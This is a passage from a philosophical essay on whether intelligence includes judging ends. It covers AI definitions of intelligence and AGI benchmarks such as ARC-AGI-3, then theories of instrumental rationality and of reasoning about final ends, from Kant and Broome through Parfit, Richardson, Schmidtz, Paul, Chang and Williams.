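The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the usual way of building AI the "standard model". As Müller and Cannon quote him, "we build optimising machines, we feed objectives into them, and off they go". Russell thinks this is dangerous because people are bad at stating what they want. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he proposes machines whose only aim is to satisfy people's preferences. These machines would start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from what people do.

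Such a machine has a reason to ask before acting when it is uncertain what its owner wants. Suppose a household robot is about to throw away a box of old letters. It assigns a 60% chance to its owner being glad, which is worth 10 to her, and a 40% chance to her being upset, which is worth −10. Throwing the letters away has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot asks first, she will say yes only when she would be glad, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. A robot that was certain she wanted the letters gone would gain nothing by asking. The result depends on her knowing what she wants and on the question being little trouble to her.

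Russell's robot thinks a great deal about ends, but they are other people's, and it treats what they are as a factual question. It might decide that its owner's instructions don't match what she really wants, but it doesn't consider whether what she really wants is worth having, and it can't give up the aim of satisfying her. If it worked for Nadia, it would probably book the flights. Russell's proposal is about what to make machines want. He still calls an entity intelligent roughly to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve what it wants, given what it has perceived.

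### Learning, novelty and a battery of tests

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, taking into account what the system already knew, how much practice it had and how far the new situations differ from the old ones. If two people start the accordion from scratch and have the same ten lessons, the one who then plays unfamiliar tunes better has learned more efficiently. Chollet thinks skill itself is the wrong thing to measure, because a programmer can make a system skilled by giving it enough data.

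In Chollet's mathematical definition of intelligence, every task comes with a rule for scoring responses. He assumes that the system tries to score well and says he won't attempt to model why. Each task also has a value, which reflects a judgement about whether it is worth doing. To measure humanlike intelligence, one would give high values to tasks that matter in human life. The person doing the measuring sets these values, so the system isn't scored on how well it judges ends. Chollet denies that his is the one true definition.

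Gignac and Szodorai object that learning is only one part of intelligence. They prefer Legg and Hutter's definition but think it should require the goals to be new to the agent, since reaching familiar ones may show only expertise. They define artificial intelligence almost as they define human intelligence, replacing perceptual and cognitive processes with computational algorithms. They note that programmers set an AI system's goals, so a chess program's aim of winning isn't its own. Their general definition doesn't rule out a goal such as "find out what is worth doing with your retirement", which might be new to someone. Their practical definition probably does, because it requires tasks that testers can mark against widely agreed criteria, as they can mark a vocabulary test.

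*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without using psychologists' research on it. One exception is *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To test for this, it scores AI on ten broad abilities from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence, each worth 10% of the total. The abilities include general knowledge, reasoning, working memory and speed. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%, though both scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

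The long, detailed list of tests from Hendrycks and colleagues includes rhyming, drawing circles quickly with a mouse and judging simple patterns in music, but not judging goals. Planning appears under reasoning, where it means devising a series of actions "to achieve a specific goal". Some tests involve goals indirectly, since answering questions about other people's states of mind requires understanding what they want. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their list isn't exhaustive. Their one-sentence definition leaves room for judging goals, because well-educated adults do sometimes reconsider their goals and may do it well or badly. The tests don't cover this ability, so a system could score 100% without being any good at it.

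### Definitions in use in 2026

Laboratories and evaluators have not settled on one definition of general intelligence. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, sorts the main proposals by what they count as an achievement: performance on tasks, the replacement of human workers, a profile of mental abilities, or efficiency in learning. Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* framework rates systems by how well they perform and over how wide a range of tasks. Aguilera Briones says that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each use working definitions that suit their own plans.

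OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Hendrycks and colleagues note that OpenAI and Microsoft have also reportedly treated it as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, a definition they reject because the iPhone has made billions without being intelligent. Both the charter and DeepMind's levels leave open whether a system must judge ends well, since that depends on which work or tasks the assessor counts. Some valuable work consists largely of deciding what to aim at, as when the head of a hospital decides whether to close the maternity ward.

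The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet helped to found, has come closer to including ends in its definition of AGI. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The test of the same name consists of small puzzle games on a grid of coloured cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or what counts as winning. The score depends on how many moves the player needs compared with a human. If a good human player finishes a level in 10 moves and a machine takes 100, the machine gets 1% for that level.

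*ARC-AGI-3* lists goal-setting among the four abilities it tests, and describes it as identifying "interesting or desirable future states" without instructions. An earlier report from the foundation, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), calls this ability goal acquisition. That name is better because the designers have already decided how each level ends, and the player has to discover that goal. The instructions to the AI systems also include the sentence "Your goal is to win." A player that worked out how to win but used its moves to make a symmetrical pattern instead would score nothing.

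When the test came out in the spring of 2026, the best AI system scored 0.5%, although at least two of the ten people who tried each game had finished it. A high score would be strong evidence that a system can work out the goal of an unfamiliar game, but the test doesn't measure whether the system can tell if a game is worth playing.

### Is this what intelligence is?

The measures that leave out judging ends do so for much the same reason: testers need right answers they can agree on. The difficulty of scoring such judgement is a good reason to leave it out of a test, but a poor reason to think it isn't part of intelligence.

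Ordinary speech gives better support to those who define intelligence by goals. Nadia's friends call her foolish, but they would be surprised to hear anyone call her unintelligent. People also speak of brilliant fraudsters and of gifted chemists who make poison gas. If intelligence included choosing good ends, these descriptions should sound contradictory, but they don't. Aristotle's distinction between cleverness and practical wisdom fits this way of talking.

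But people don't always use "intelligent" so narrowly. Legg and Hutter quote a definition by Alfred Binet, who helped devise the first modern intelligence test. He thought the fundamental faculty was judgement, "otherwise called good sense". A teenager who learns three programming languages to win an argument with a stranger is clever, but many people would hesitate to say he has good sense. Legg and Hutter take Binet to mean success in dealing with one's circumstances, which is part of what he meant. They don't argue that it is all he meant, so their claim to have found the essence of intelligence goes too far.

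Skill in reaching given ends is therefore one of the things people mean by intelligence, and probably the most useful definition for building and testing machines. Aguilera Briones argues that better evidence about what AI systems can do won't by itself end the disagreement over "AGI", because the rival definitions rest partly on different views about what is worth counting. The same is true of "intelligence". An engineer who knew everything about how a machine behaved would still have to choose between Legg and Hutter's use of the word and Binet's.

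## Can someone choose means perfectly and still be irrational?

People can be both intelligent and irrational, so agreeing on what "intelligence" means would not settle whether Nadia is irrational. Her case raises the norm question of whether pursuing its ends flawlessly makes an agent fully rational. Philosophers who discuss this question usually start from the rule that people should take the means to their ends, which almost nobody rejects, and ask what kind of rule it is.

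### Kant's hypothetical imperative

Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) distinguishes two kinds of commands of reason. A hypothetical imperative applies to a person because of some end she has, such as the command to train if she wants to run a marathon. A categorical imperative, such as the command not to make false promises, applies to her whatever her ends are. Kant points out that some hypothetical imperatives don't depend on whether the end is good. He says that a doctor's instructions for curing a man and a poisoner's instructions for killing him are equally valuable insofar as they achieve their purpose.

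Kant bases all hypothetical imperatives on the single principle that whoever wills an end also wills the necessary means within his power, so far as reason decisively influences what he does. Kant thinks this follows from what it is to will an end. For example, it takes geometry to discover that one can bisect a line by drawing two intersecting arcs from its ends. But if someone knows that this is the only way, she can't fully will to bisect the line without also willing to draw the arcs. *The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason*, a defence of Kant's theory, likewise treats how to achieve something as a theoretical question, because it is about what is the case.

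Kant needs the qualification about reason's influence because people sometimes fail to will the means to their ends. A man may intend to catch the six o'clock train, know that he has to leave at half past five, and still stay on the sofa.

### Three ways to comply

Broome (2005), in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, states the modern version of Kant's principle. Rationality requires of a person that, if she intends an end and believes that some means is necessary to it, she intends the means. His exact formula adds the condition that she believes the means won't come about unless she intends it. Suppose someone intends to catch a plane at ten and believes that she must be awake at six to do so. She needn't intend to be awake at six if she is getting up at five anyway.

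Suppose a man called Leonard intends to murder his uncle and believes that he must buy poison to do it, but doesn't intend to buy any. He is irrational, and he can stop being irrational by deciding to buy the poison, giving up the murder, or no longer believing that he needs poison. The requirement of instrumental rationality doesn't favour any of these, because it only forbids having the first intention and the belief without also intending to buy the poison. Leonard surely should give up the murder, but something other than this requirement must explain why.

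Philosophers call this the wide form, because the requirement covers the whole "if … then" sentence. In the narrow form, if Leonard intends the murder and believes he needs poison, rationality requires him to intend to buy it. That leaves him only one way to comply. If people also always have a reason to do what rationality requires, Leonard has given himself a reason to buy poison just by deciding on murder. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and Broome doesn't find it credible. He says that an end may be pointless, stupid or harmful, and that nobody can create a reason to pursue it simply by adopting it.

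The difference between the two forms matters because people have used the requirement to argue that all reasons depend on a person's ends. Kiesewetter and Worsnip reconstruct the argument from Stephen Darwall's *Impartial Reason* (1983). In the example, Jo intends to kill Jay as violently as possible and believes that using a cleaver would be the most violent way, but doesn't intend to use one. On this argument, Jo is irrational, so Jo's end must have given Jo a reason to use the cleaver. Darwall answers that Jo's attitudes fail to cohere, which implies nothing about what Jo has reason to do.

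### Does the wide form avoid bootstrapping?

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argues that the wide form doesn't help if rational requirements give people reasons. If Leonard has a reason either to give up the murder or to buy poison, then he has a reason to do each, since either would satisfy the requirement. Raz thinks this conclusion is absurd, so he denies that rational requirements always give people reasons. On his view, people have reason to be rational agents in general, but may have no reason to meet a particular requirement on a given occasion.

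Broome rejects Raz's inference. Suppose a woman has good reason to avoid being hungry this afternoon. Eating the lunch on the table or killing herself would prevent the hunger, but she has no reason at all to kill herself. Broome also compares reasoning about reasons with reasoning about necessity. Necessarily, anyone who is a nephew has an aunt or an uncle. Leonard is a nephew, but it doesn't follow that he necessarily has an aunt or an uncle, since his parents could have been only children. In the same way, Leonard may have a reason to make it true that, if he intends the murder, he buys poison, without having a reason to buy poison.

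The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping*, by Niko Kolodny and John Brunero, describes a harder case. A ruler can stay in power only if he intends to kill a rival, and he can't give up either his intention to stay in power or his belief about what that requires. He can then comply with the wide-scope requirement only by intending to kill the rival. If he ought to comply, and people ought to do whatever is necessary to do what they ought to do, then he ought to intend to kill the rival.

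Michael Bratman, who introduced the objection about bootstrapping, answers that people have reason to be coherent only because they have reason to govern themselves. Someone who can't revise an end isn't governing himself in that part of his life, so he has no reason to be coherent there. But the ruler might not know that he can't revise his end. If he reflects carefully before deciding on the killing, he seems to be governing himself.

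The two forms of the requirement have much the same practical effect on an agent whose ends really are fixed. The agent can't drop the end, and it shouldn't drop its beliefs if they fit its evidence, so it can be coherent only by taking the means. The wide form doesn't require Leonard to buy poison, mainly because he can change his mind instead.

Even for people who can change their minds, the three ways of complying don't seem equally good. If Leonard decides that he doesn't need poison to kill his uncle, only because he doesn't want to go to the shop, he is guilty of wishful thinking. Critics take this as evidence against the wide form, which treats all three alike. Its defenders answer that separate rules govern what people may base their beliefs on. They are probably right, because Leonard's new belief would be just as badly supported if he had no plans for his uncle.

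### Why be coherent?

Broome says that grammar and convention, like rationality, require things of people, and that we can always ask whether anyone has reason to comply. In *Is rationality normative?* (2007), he distinguishes three answers for rationality. The strong answer is that a rational requirement always settles what a person ought to do. The medium answer is that the requirement is always a reason, but other reasons can outweigh it, as they might if having contradictory beliefs would somehow prevent a war. The weak answer is that there is always some reason to comply, though it may not be the requirement itself. Broome is inclined to believe the medium answer but can't find a convincing argument even for the weak one. Kolodny argues in *Why be rational?* (2005) that people have no reason to be rational as such.

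One explanation of why coherence matters is that incoherent plans waste resources. Kiesewetter and Worsnip describe someone who intends to go to the supermarket and knows she must cycle there, but doesn't intend to get on her bike. She is incoherent, even though she could reasonably either go or stay at home. Kiesewetter argues elsewhere that keeping an intention one won't carry out risks wasting resources. She might, for example, turn down a lift from a neighbour because she thinks the shopping is taken care of. This explains well why coherence is usually useful, but some intentions that are never carried out waste nothing.

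*Intention and Prediction in Means End Reasoning* (2020) proposes that an instrumental reason is a reason to do something for the sake of a particular end. On a simpler view, if someone would cycle to the supermarket, whatever reasons she has for going there are also reasons for getting on the bike. The paper objects that this view fails when a person has several permissible options. If she has decided to stay at home and read, for instance, her reasons for going to the supermarket would still count in favour of getting on the bike.

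Nadia meets the requirement every autumn by booking her flights, but she would meet it just as well by giving up the card. So she can't defend the flights by saying that rationality requires them, and her friends can't use the requirement to criticise her.

### Korsgaard's argument that some ends must be required

Korsgaard (2008) argues in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, first published in 1997, that people are required to take the means to their ends only if there are some ends they are required to have.

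Korsgaard begins from the idea that people can break any genuine requirement. In one example, Howard needs a course of injections to live past fifty but refuses because he has a horror of needles. He seems irrational. But if a person's end is simply whatever he most wants when he acts, Howard's end was to avoid the needles, and he achieved it perfectly. On that view, nobody could fail to take the means to their ends. She concludes that having an end must involve a commitment to it that one can fail to keep.

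Korsgaard then asks why the commitment should bind Howard. If he sees no reason to live past fifty, and merely finds himself pursuing that end, he seems to have no reason to put up with the injections. The commitment binds him only if he regards his end as giving him a reason. Korsgaard thinks the end's authority comes from his autonomy, his ability to make laws for himself, and that moral requirements have the same source.

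The first part of the argument works against anyone who identifies ends with strongest desires, but many philosophers now identify them with intentions. They can say that Howard still intends to live even when he sees the needle and wants more than anything to leave. The second part shows at most that people must regard their ends as worth pursuing. A juror who sincerely votes to convict must regard the defendant as guilty, but it doesn't follow that any defendant is guilty. Korsgaard could answer that no further fact is needed, because an end gets its authority from a person's commitment to it. But then Leonard's commitment might give authority to murder, unless she can also show, as Kant tried to, that nobody can consistently will such an end.

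It is also doubtful that people must regard their ends as worth pursuing. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*, agrees with Korsgaard that people can choose independently of their desires, but questions her view that choosing something involves endorsing it. A man who pursues an affair against his better judgement doesn't endorse it, yet he still seems irrational if he won't take the steps it requires.

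### Dreier's reply

James Dreier defends a Humean view in *Humean Doubts about the Practical Justification of Morality* (1997), but he agrees with Korsgaard that the rule about means can't rest on a desire. Suppose a woman wants to sleep better and knows that she would if she gave up coffee after lunch, but knowing this doesn't motivate her at all. Giving her another desire, to take the means to her ends, wouldn't help, because she would act on it only if she already took the means to her ends.

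Dreier compares someone who doesn't follow the rule about means with the tortoise in a story by Lewis Carroll. The tortoise accepts the premises of a valid argument but not its conclusion. Achilles adds a further premise, that the conclusion follows from the others, and the tortoise accepts it but still won't draw the conclusion. Dreier infers that the rule about means has a special status, because a person who doesn't follow it can't act for reasons at all. Moral rules don't share this status, because someone who rejects morality can still act for reasons.

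If Dreier is right, the rule about means can have a special status even if no end is worth having in itself. But he also accepts a norm that holds whatever people want, so Humeans can't dismiss other norms just because no desire supports them. Nor is the rule about means the only one with this status, since we couldn't persuade someone who ignored all evidence by giving her evidence that she shouldn't.

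Other Humeans are less worried about where the rule comes from. *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality* (2001) responds to the complaint that instrumental reasons have no foundation by arguing that justification has to stop somewhere on any theory, not just a Humean one. Finlay (2023), in *Against All Reason?*, doubts that there is an instrumental norm at all. One reason for doubt is that someone who knows he must leave now to catch his train, and feels no inclination either to leave or to change his plans, arguably doesn't intend to catch it. If so, nobody who sees his own situation clearly can break the rule. Taking the means would then be part of having an end, and Nadia would deserve little credit for it.

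### The man who turns on radios

The arguments so far concern the rule about means. Other philosophers describe people who follow that rule perfectly and ask whether something is still wrong with them.

Warren Quinn, in *Putting Rationality in its Place* (1993), imagines being disposed to turn on any radio he sees is off. He doesn't want to hear music or news, he doesn't mind silence, and he has no further purpose. Someone like this could be very good at turning radios on, and might even carry spare batteries. Quinn denies that the disposition gives him even a weak reason to turn on a radio. He concludes that a desire gives someone a reason only if it involves seeing something good in what he desires.

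Humeans can answer that the man has an urge, not a desire. We normally expect someone who wants something to enjoy the thought of getting it, or at least to feel drawn to it. If the man is delighted to think of a radio playing in an empty kitchen, it is much easier to believe he has some reason to turn it on, just as people who love collecting bottle tops have some reason to collect them.

This reply weakens Quinn's conclusion, since a person can enjoy a thought without judging that anything about it is good. But Humeans who accept the reply can no longer say that whatever drives a person's behaviour gives him reasons. An agent could then be excellent at finding means and have no reason to do anything it does. It is less clear whether the man is irrational. His attitudes cohere, so he is irrational only if rationality also requires people to respond correctly to their reasons, and many people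 would sooner think he had a compulsion than call him irrational.

### The man who doesn't care about future Tuesdays

Derek Parfit's best-known example, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), is a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about those he will have on a future Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anyone. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows how much it will hurt and that it will happen to him, and he doesn't think Tuesdays are special in any other way. Parfit thinks his preference is irrational, because the day of the week is no reason to care less about agony.

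Sharon Street replies in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) that the man seems irrational partly because we haven't imagined him properly. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post that disagrees with Street, reports her view that if his preferences change at midnight and he regrets having chosen the agony, his earlier and later selves are effectively in conflict. On Monday he might even have to lock the door to stop himself from cancelling the operation on Tuesday morning.

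We can instead imagine a man whose attitudes fit together all week. When Tuesday comes, he has the sensation but still doesn't mind it, and he has no regrets on Wednesday. Street thinks such a man would be very strange but wouldn't be making a mistake, because what matters to someone depends on that person's own attitudes, and this man's attitudes differ from ours.

Her reply is persuasive about this second man, but largely because he doesn't seem to suffer. Some patients on morphine say they still feel their pain but it no longer bothers them, and nobody thinks they are irrational for not minding. His case is therefore a weak test of whether people have reason to avoid agony.

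Parfit's original man, who does mind pain when Tuesday comes, is a better test. On Monday he intends to avoid Wednesday's pain and takes the means to avoid it. On Tuesday he wants the operation to stop and does what he can to stop it. Broome's requirement can't explain what is wrong with him, because it applies to the attitudes a person has at one time. An instrumentalist could add a rule that people must also take account of their future ends, but would then have to explain why someone who doesn't now care about those ends should follow it. The need to take means to present ends doesn't explain that.

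### Nozick and the part that every theory shares

In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), Robert Nozick calls instrumental rationality the default theory, because everyone who discusses rationality can take it for granted, but he doesn't think it is the whole of rationality. He suggests, for example, that a person's preferences should fit her preferences about what to prefer. A smoker who wishes he didn't want cigarettes doesn't meet this condition. But Nozick admits that nobody yet has a theory of rational goals adequate to refute Hume's claim that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger.

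Even if every theory of rationality includes instrumental rationality, it may not be enough alone. In *Rational Powers in Action I*, Sergio Tenenbaum sketches a familiar division in which one theory covers how a rational person chooses a conception of the good life and another covers how she pursues it efficiently. He finds the sketch too narrow, but it shows how someone can accept instrumental rationality, which Nozick says all theories share, and still expect rationality to include more.

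There is good reason to think rational action requires more than well-chosen means, because epistemologists, as Kiesewetter and Worsnip report, widely reject theories on which rational beliefs need only cohere. A man who believed in astrology and adjusted all his other beliefs to fit would still be irrational, because he ignored his evidence. It would be odd if rational people had to respond to reasons when deciding what to believe but not when deciding what to do. Instrumentalists can reply that evidence bears on whether a belief is true, while nothing comparable shows that an end is correct. The comparison therefore doesn't refute them, but they need to explain why ends are different.

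The murder cases are much weaker evidence that instrumental rationality is incomplete. Nearly everyone thinks that Leonard ought not to kill his uncle, but it doesn't follow that he is irrational. Broome says the same about Hume's example of preferring the destruction of the world to the scratching of his finger. Hume could agree that this preference is immoral, and that people therefore ought not to have it, while denying that it is contrary to the faculty of reason. Philosophers who call a coherent murderer irrational may only be expressing how much they object to his ends.

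Parfit's man hurts nobody but himself, so moral disapproval can't explain our reaction to him. His case shows that someone can pursue each day's ends perfectly and still be irrational, even if none of those ends is wicked. It leaves open whether an end can be irrational when someone holds it steadily and never regrets it. Nadia would be like him if she booked the flights every autumn knowing that she would be miserable about the money every January. But she doesn't regret the flights, so her friends still need an argument that the card itself isn't worth wanting.

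## Can final ends be reasoned about?

If Nadia's friends tell her that the card isn't worth wanting, she can ask what they are judging it by. If they say that it does little for her happiness, she can ask why happiness should be the test. Her friends must either name a further standard, which she can also question, or argue in a circle, or stop at some end they can't justify. Many people infer from this regress worry that nobody can reason about ends except by asking whether they serve some higher end, which itself goes unexamined.

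The regress worry depends on the assumption that people can judge an end only by measuring it against a higher one. They don't judge beliefs that way. A detective who finds a train ticket in a suspect's coat may stop believing that he was at home. The next day she may decide that somebody planted the ticket, because it clashes with everything else she knows. She can change her mind both times without relying on a belief that is beyond question. But beliefs can be false, and Humeans deny that ends can be mistaken in any similar way. So the comparison shows that the worry isn't decisive, but it doesn't show how anyone could reason about an end.

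### A good library

Suppose a town council has £3 million and instructions to give the town "a good library". At first the councillors picture a handsome building full of books, so they look into buying the old corn exchange and hiring an architect. Then the librarian tells them that the people who used the old library most were children from an estate across the river and adults with no computer at home. Few of them could easily get to the corn exchange. After some argument, the council decides that a good library is one that everyone in town can reach without a car and use after work.

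This changes what counts as a means. Buying the corn exchange no longer helps much, but running a later bus, which nobody had connected with libraries, now does. The new description also exposes a conflict that nobody could see while the end was just "a good library". The council pays for a building once, but it has to pay evening staff every year, with money it was going to spend on keeping the swimming pool open.

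Aurel Kolnai argues in *Deliberation is of Ends* (1962) that people who seem to be deliberating about means are really weighing ends. A council that knows two sites would both work, for example, still has to decide whether saving a row of lime trees matters more than sparing pensioners a steep walk.

Henry Richardson has developed the fullest account of how people make ends definite, a process he calls specification. In *Specifying ends*, a chapter of *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends*, Richardson (1994) treats it as an alternative to both applying a rule and finding means. He says the ends people start with need not cover every possible case. The council can therefore add details about where, when and for whom without contradicting its original aim, and achieving the more definite end also achieves the original one.

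Richardson anticipates the reply that this is a "purely verbal victory", because even if people modify their ends as they deliberate, it doesn't follow that they do so rationally. The council might have specified "a good library" as one with a marble staircase. The answer he had suggested in his dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends* (1986), is that people should choose the specification that best fits all their ends together. A person's trained perception of the situation helps her notice which ends are relevant. A councillor who knows the estate, for instance, may realise that parents won't let their children use the footbridge after dark. The council might then open a small branch on the estate four evenings a week and keep the pool.

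No single end serves as the standard here, because the council uses the pool to judge the library's hours and could use the library to judge the pool. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, thought rational choice required a common measure of value. In a review of *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends*, Garver reports Richardson's answer that people's firmest convictions about what is good are often quite concrete. The councillors may be surer that the children on the estate should have somewhere to read than they are of any general theory of welfare. For Richardson, the person deliberating decides when to stop and doesn't need an ultimate principle to do so. Garver notes that some people will dislike this, since an end that reasoning supports today may lose its support tomorrow.

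If people's ends are bad, the specification that best fits them may also be bad. If the councillors cared only about the value of their own houses, they could specify a good library as one that raised property prices in their street, and that specification would fit their other ends perfectly. In *Interpersonal deliberation*, Richardson (1994) extends his account to people deliberating together. This may help, because a member from the estate would bring other ends to the meeting, but only if the others care about her ends or need her vote.

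Schmidtz objects that specifying an end isn't deliberating about it. A man can wonder whether to wear a maroon tie without wondering whether to wear a suit. Similarly, the council never asked whether the town should have a library. *Practical Rationality and the Limits of Instrumentalism*, a dissertation that defends instrumentalism, likewise argues that some disputes about the rationality of final ends are really about what constitutes those ends. The tie is a slightly unfair example, because everyone already knows what a suit is, while the councillors had to work out what they were trying to provide. But Schmidtz is right that specifying an end leaves the general end in place.

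People also drop ends as they learn more about them. Garver describes someone who wants to be a doctor but finds law school more appealing the more he sees of medicine. Garver counts this as deliberating about an end. An instrumentalist will suspect that the student wanted interesting work all along and has found a better means to it. That is sometimes true, but if the student had never thought about whether work should be interesting until he spent a dull month on a ward, the instrumentalist is inferring the earlier end from the later choice.

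### Choosing something to live for

Schmidtz has his own way out of the regress, using only means and ends. He imagines a teenager, Kate, who doesn't know what to do with her life but badly wants to settle on a career. She achieves that end by deciding to become a surgeon. Schmidtz calls her original end "maieutic", after the Greek for midwifery, because people achieve such an end by acquiring other ends. Finding someone to love is another example.

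Schmidtz argues that surgery can be a final end for Kate even though she chose it in order to have a career, because her reasons for choosing an end can differ from her later reasons for pursuing it. If she had become a surgeon only for prestige and then stopped caring about prestige, she would have no reason to carry on. But her wish to settle on a career ended once she had chosen one, and she still wants to operate. The difference is even clearer in marriage. Kate may have married because she wanted somebody to devote herself to. If her husband were still only a means to that, then after his death she could go back to looking for somebody, as if she had never met him.

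All of Kate's searches serve the broader end of finding something to live for, which looks like the kind of unexamined end we would expect if the regress worry were right. Schmidtz thinks people can justify this end too. Having something to live for makes them more likely to survive, and surviving lets them do the things they live for. He accepts that this is a circle but thinks it is harmless, because its links are factual claims that could have been false. People may begin with a bare instinct to survive, he says, but they leave it behind.

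However, every link in the circle could hold without anything in it being worth having. For example, a man's campaign to ruin his former business partner gives him a reason to live, and staying alive lets him continue the campaign.

Schmidtz suggests some ways to compare ends. An end tends to give a person more to live for if it suits her talents, if it is neither too easy nor overwhelming, and if other people come to depend on her. He worries about a chess grandmaster who finds chess supremely important partly because he is losing the capacity to care about anything else. Nadia's card does fairly well by most of these standards, since she is good at planning and the airline sets her a new problem nearly every year. Her friends' best objection would be that she, like the grandmaster, is losing the capacity to care about anything else.

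Schmidtz agrees that choosing a final end in this way is instrumental. He wants to show how much ordinary means-end reasoning can do, and Kate's case shows that it can do more than people usually think. An agent that reasoned only about means could acquire new final ends if it already wanted to find some. But Schmidtz defends the rationality of choosing an end, not the end itself. A shy man might have a good reason to take up golf if all his colleagues play. He might later love golf for its own sake, but his original reason would have no bearing on whether golf is worth loving.

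### Learning from experience

Kate will probably learn more about whether surgery is worth doing by operating than by thinking about her need for a career. Millgram's *Practical Induction* (1997) develops a theory of this kind of learning. In a review of the book, Buckareff gives the example of someone who has enjoyed many pints of Guinness, judges that each was worth drinking, and concludes that Guinness is worth drinking. This is reasoning from particular cases to a general claim, as when people conclude from many wet Aprils that April is usually wet. On this account, justification stops at experience and doesn't need a higher end.

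Buckareff considers the objection that nothing about this reasoning is specially practical. The drinker may simply predict that he will enjoy the next pint and combine the prediction with a desire for an enjoyable beer. Millgram accepts that this sometimes happens. But he argues that people often face new situations in which they have no desire that matches what they are about to learn, so they have to find out from experience how new things matter.

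Suppose the council runs a temporary library in an empty shop during building work. The same dozen retired men come every morning and mostly talk. The councillors had thought of a library as a place for reading, but after a few months they come to think that the company is worth providing for its own sake. An instrumentalist can say that the councillors already wanted residents to be less lonely. That is quite likely, so this isn't the sort of case Millgram needs. A better one would be the first person ever to keep a pet, who could hardly have had an existing desire that a cat would satisfy.

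Buckareff isn't certain that Millgram has answered the objection. Instrumentalists could say that everyone has a very general desire for whatever turns out to be satisfying. Millgram denies that people have desires this general. Even if they do, such a desire couldn't guide their actions until they had found out what satisfies them, so both sides can agree that people learn from experience which ends to adopt. But Millgram thinks people can learn from experience that something is worth doing, while instrumentalists think they learn only what they like.

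### Ends whose worth one can't yet see

Sometimes people have to choose before they have the experience they would need to choose well, a problem L. A. Paul discusses in *Transformative Experience* (2014). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* defines a transformative experience as one that teaches people something they could learn in no other way and also changes them personally, for instance by altering their core preferences. Falling in love for the first time is one example. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformative Experience* gives parenthood as another, and adds that other people can't tell someone what being herself will be like after she has a child.

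Expected utility is hard to apply when a choice will change the chooser's preferences. Suppose a woman now rates a life with a child at 4 and a life without one at 6, but as a mother she would rate them at 9 and 2. She should remain childless according to her present ratings and have the child according to her future ones, and the theory doesn't determine which she should use. Paul thinks she may not even be able to assign the ratings, because she doesn't know what being a parent would be like for her. Paul suggests that she instead ask whether she wants to discover what her new life and preferences would be. That is a sensible question, but she would be answering it based on what she wants now.

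Carel and Kidd (2019), in *Expanding transformative experience*, argue that many such changes come about gradually and cumulatively. In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard discusses people who work towards such a change on purpose, such as a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to come to love classical music. The student can't yet hear what is good about a string quartet, so she can't have quite the same reason for listening as her teacher. But she isn't just after a good mark, since she would be disappointed if she got one and still found quartets dull. Callard calls her reason "proleptic", meaning that it anticipates a value she only partly grasps. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre thinks children learn the point of chess in a similar way, by playing it.

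Callard's description is convincing, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that people always know what they are aiming at. But a recruit to a cult might have a similar experience. He might sense that the older members see something he doesn't, work for years to see it too, and end up grateful. To say that the student has learned something and the recruit has been fooled, we need to know that quartets are worth loving and the cult isn't. Humeans will say that the student wanted to become someone who loves quartets, and succeeded.

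People can know what is good about two ends and still be unable to rank them. Suppose a town council has enough money left for either a children's room or an archive of the town's history, and after long discussion the members think neither is better. If the two were exactly equal, a small improvement to one, such as more comfortable chairs in the archive, would make it better than the other. But the members don't think better chairs would settle it. Ruth Chang argues in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that options like these may be "on a par", meaning comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equal. No utility function can represent this, because it assigns each option a number, and if two numbers aren't equal, one is larger. Her critics answer that the comparison is merely vague, or that one option is better but nobody can tell which.

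In later work, Chang argues that people can commit themselves to one of two such options and thereby give themselves a reason to prefer it. Chang thinks people can create reasons in this way only when their other reasons don't settle the matter. Her view therefore doesn't allow the bootstrapping that would give Leonard a reason to buy poison because he has decided on murder, since he has excellent reasons not to kill his uncle. Schmidtz's advice is more modest. When someone can't rank two careers, or two cars, there comes a point where staying undecided is worse than picking one. Humeans can accept that advice, since it doesn't require reason to show that either option is more worth having.

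### How much can a Humean accept?

Williams (1979), in *Internal and External Reasons*, shows that Humeans can accept much more than the simple view that a person has a reason to do something only if it would satisfy one of her desires. He thinks this view is roughly right but needs correcting. A man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes petrol for gin has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it. Williams also holds that reasons can come from a person's loyalties, projects, emotional reactions and habits of evaluation, as well as her desires. Together, he calls these her subjective motivational set. An internal reason is one that depends on something in this set.

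People can deliberate from their motivations in many ways besides looking for what would cause the result they want. They can find time for two things that seem to conflict, or decide which matters more. They can also work out what would make for an entertaining evening, just as they might work out what would make a good library. Wiggins found this kind of deliberation in Aristotle too. Imagination can also create desires or remove them. Someone who has longed to live on a boat, for example, may lose the desire after imagining February there. Williams therefore doesn't treat a person's motivations as fixed. He says there are "no fixed boundaries on the continuum from rational thought to inspiration and conversion".

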